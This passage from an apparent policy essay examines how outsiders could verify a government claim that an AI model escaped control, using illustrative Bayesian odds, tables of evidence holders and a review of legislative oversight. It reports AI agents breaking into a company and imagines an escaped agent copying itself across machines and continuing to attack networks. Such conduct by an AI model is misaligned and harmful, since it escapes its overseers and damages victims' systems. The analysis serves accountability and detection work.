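The opposite theory is that AI attacks are invented. In *There Is No Rogue AI*, an article from the conspiracy site NaturalNews, Adams (2026) attributes the outages to glitches and incompetence. This roughly matches the FAA's account of the ground stop. But Adams also claims that every supposed AI incident traces back to human instructions, and predicts a staged AI attack on banks or the power grid as an excuse for emergency government control. The first claim fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly, because the outside review found no person who had told the agents to attack that company. Anyone who accepts the prediction will treat a real attack as the staged one, so no government announcement could change their mind.

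### A hypothetical takeover

Suppose a government announces that an AI model has escaped its developer's control, says the proof is classified, and takes over the developer's systems. Critics would ask several questions, and different parties would initially hold the records that could answer them.

| Question in dispute | Most useful records | Who holds them at first | What officials could probably publish |
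|---|---|---|---|
| Did an AI agent attack anyone outside the company? | Server logs | The victims | Times, addresses and the names of victims who agree |
| Which model did it? | Transcripts and usage logs | The developer | The model's version and log entries that match a victim's |
| Why did it act? | Prompts, training records and repeat tests | The developer | The prompt, the number of tests and how often the model misbehaved |
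| Is it still running elsewhere? | Network traffic and billing records | Cloud companies | The number of machines and any addresses already shut down |
| Was a takeover necessary? | Messages between officials and the developer | Both | A timeline and the legal order |

Outsiders could find some evidence without anyone's permission. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used 14 expert interviews to work out how open sources might reveal an AI system operating outside human control. For example, public records of domain names and website certificates might show an agent making unexpected connections or copying itself to new machines. But they rate this as difficult without help from regulators, and they conclude that open sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Companies hold many of the most revealing records, such as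 the model's telemetry and internal logs.

Their suggestion about cloud companies is more promising here. A highly capable model needs a great deal of computing power, which only a few providers supply, so an escaped agent would probably leave traces with one of them. If officials had seized only the developer's systems, a provider's records would be an independent check. This would not work if the agent ran entirely on private machines.

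The usual argument for secrecy, that disclosure would expose a source, is weaker here than for a wiretap because AI developers are already known to keep transcripts. Publishing part of a transcript could still do harm if it included victims' data, trade secrets or instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw. Officials could remove those passages and still release the prompt and the times. If they had first learned of the escape from an intercepted call, they could keep the call secret and rely on the transcripts in public.

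They could also publish a hash of each complete record on the day of the takeover, so that an inspector could detect later changes. This would not rule out earlier tampering, so it would help if the developer or a cloud company had made its own copies before officials arrived.

### How much a bare assertion is worth

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the announcement should change a reader's view. Suppose the reader starts with even odds that the escape is real. Suppose also that a government would make the announcement 60 per cent of the time if it faced a real escape, and 20 per cent of the time if it did not. The announcement is then three times as likely if the escape is real, so the odds rise to three to one, or 75 per cent.

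Suppose officials then release something outsiders can check, such as a victim's logs that match the agent's transcript, and this evidence is nine times as likely to appear if the escape is real as if it is not. The odds that it is real rise to 27 to one, or about 96 per cent. A more sceptical reader, who first gave the claim a 10 per cent chance, would reach 25 per cent after the announcement and 75 per cent after the disclosure.

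If the government already wanted control of the developer, it would be more likely to make a false or exaggerated claim, which lowers the first ratio. The table uses the same even starting odds and the same 60 per cent chance that the government would announce a real escape.

| Chance of the announcement if there was no escape | Ratio | Belief after the announcement | Belief after the disclosure as well |
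|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 75% | 96% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 93% |
| 60% | 1 | 50% | 90% |

In the last row, the government would make the same announcement whether or not the escape was real, so readers learn nothing from the announcement, but the disclosure is still persuasive. This holds only if officials can't easily fake or select what they disclose. If they control the only copy of the logs, a convincing extract might be only twice as likely when the escape is real as when it isn't. Belief in the middle row would then reach 75 per cent instead of 93.

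A government's refusal to publish anything is also evidence against its claim, though often weak evidence. Suppose a government would disclose something checkable 45 per cent of the time if its case were real and 5 per cent of the time if it were false. It would then publish nothing 55 per cent of the time with a real case and 95 per cent with a false one, so silence should reduce the reader's belief in the claim from 75 per cent to about 63. If the chances of disclosure were only 9 and 1 per cent, because this government hardly ever publishes evidence, silence would reduce that belief only to about 73 per cent.

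The ratio of nine also applies only to the claim that the evidence bears on. Matching logs could show that the developer's agent had been inside a victim's network, but they would look much the same if an employee had ordered the attack or a careless test had left the internet connection open. A reader could reasonably become almost certain that the agent broke in without becoming any surer that the model had escaped human control.

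### Who could inspect the secret evidence

The developer would probably go to court to get its systems back, and a judge might be the first outsider able to demand reasons for the takeover. But the judge might need to decide only whether the takeover was legal, much as the judges in the Merck case interpreted an insurance policy without deciding who wrote NotPetya. In a civil case the American government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence on national security grounds and has sometimes ended lawsuits. In the Concord case prosecutors could protect their secrets only by dropping the charges, but here the government would already have control of the systems and would benefit if the case stalled.

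Legislative committees with security clearance seem better placed, but the laws that let them see classified material often bar them from examining particular operations that are still under way. Malik and colleagues propose that states be required to notify such a committee within 72 hours of authorising the use of an autonomous cyber weapon. They compared oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most one of the six could lawfully receive such a notice today. Their proposal covers only weapons, but officials would almost certainly call a takeover an ongoing operation during the weeks when scrutiny mattered most.

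Countries have different rules on legislators' access to secret information. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can require information from the intelligence agencies, but the prime minister reviews its reports before publication. India's defence committee has no legal right to classified operational briefings. American presidents must normally report covert actions to the intelligence committees of both houses, although in extraordinary circumstances they can at first tell only eight members of Congress. That duty might not apply to a takeover the government had publicly announced, because it would be hard to call the takeover covert.

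Malik and colleagues want committees to question the technical staff in private instead of relying on a written summary. They argue that officials can easily write one misleading summary but would find it much harder to keep several witnesses' false accounts consistent under repeated questioning. The idea is plausible, though they know of no direct test of it. In a takeover, the committee should also question the developer's own engineers, who would know which logs should exist and might notice if some were missing.

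Even a careful committee could tell the public only its conclusions. If its members split along party lines, most people could not judge which side was right, and a later administration could release whichever documents suited it, as happened with the 2016 assessment.

Outside evaluators would be better at explaining why the model acted. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood could compare more than a thousand transcripts, but they worked with the permission of the company they were examining. Here evaluators would need the government's permission, and it could choose ones unlikely to embarrass it. Their findings would carry more weight if they could select transcripts at random, run the model again and publish their disagreements. They could not demand that access themselves, but a judge or committee could order it. Evaluators are the most likely of the three to answer the technical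 questions, but they have no special authority to decide whether a takeover was justified.

### Where the comparison with cyberattacks fails

The earlier cases show how people argue over secret evidence, but in the hypothetical case the accuser controls the suspect's systems. The FBI could not freely examine the machines in Pyongyang. A government that had taken over an AI developer could read the transcripts and test the model repeatedly, which might produce better evidence than investigators had against North Korea or Russia. But it could also keep changing the prompt until the model did something alarming, then publish only that result. Readers would need to know the prompt and how many other tests officials had run.

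Why the attack happened would also matter more than who carried it out. Once governments had established that the GRU released NotPetya, they could impose sanctions without knowing exactly what its officers had been told to achieve. In an AI incident, everyone might agree which model was responsible and still disagree about what to do. A badly configured test calls for better isolation, and an employee's malicious order calls for prosecution. If the model pursues aims its developer did not intend, every copy may be dangerous, and the case for government control is stronger. If officials proved only that the model had broken into a computer, they would not have established the main justification for the takeover.

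In the cyber cases, a foreign state could answer the accusation, as Russia and China did, but the hypothetical case might not involve one. The developer would be the obvious party to reply, but its staff might have lost access to their records, and secrecy orders might stop them from discussing what they remembered. Its executives might even prefer the official story if it blamed an uncontrollable model rather than their careless supervision. No one could rely on the model's account either, because its explanations of its behaviour can be wrong.

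### Believing a false claim and dismissing a true one

If the public believed a false claim, the government could keep control of a company that had done nothing to justify it. Other developers might obey informal demands to avoid the same treatment. The real cause, perhaps a careless test, might go uncorrected because everyone was looking for a dangerous model.

Dismissing a true claim could be worse. An agent might go on attacking networks while their owners ignored requests to check for it, and cloud companies might refuse to shut down the machines it runs on. The doubts of November 2026 show how this could happen. Some people refused to believe that the ground stop was an accident, and Adams refused to believe that any AI had acted against its creators' instructions. Emergency managers quoted by HeadTopics warned that false alarms can reduce trust in official warnings and make it harder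 to respond to a real emergency.

People can reasonably support some precautions before they believe the claim, because the two mistakes may not be equally harmful. Suppose, again for illustration, that ignoring a real escape would do ten times as much harm as a needless temporary shutdown of the model. The shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance of a real escape is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Even the sceptical reader, who puts the chance at 25 per cent after the bare announcement, should support it.

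A government could abuse this argument by describing a catastrophe so large that almost any chance of it seems worth acting on. The chance needed to justify acting also depends on the action proposed. If a needless permanent takeover would do as much harm as ignoring a real escape, the chance of a real escape would have to exceed 50 per cent. A sceptical reader should then reject the takeover until officials produce evidence that others can check. Officials could stop the model immediately, give a court a copy of the records, and let the order expire after a few weeks unless independent inspectors confirmed the danger.
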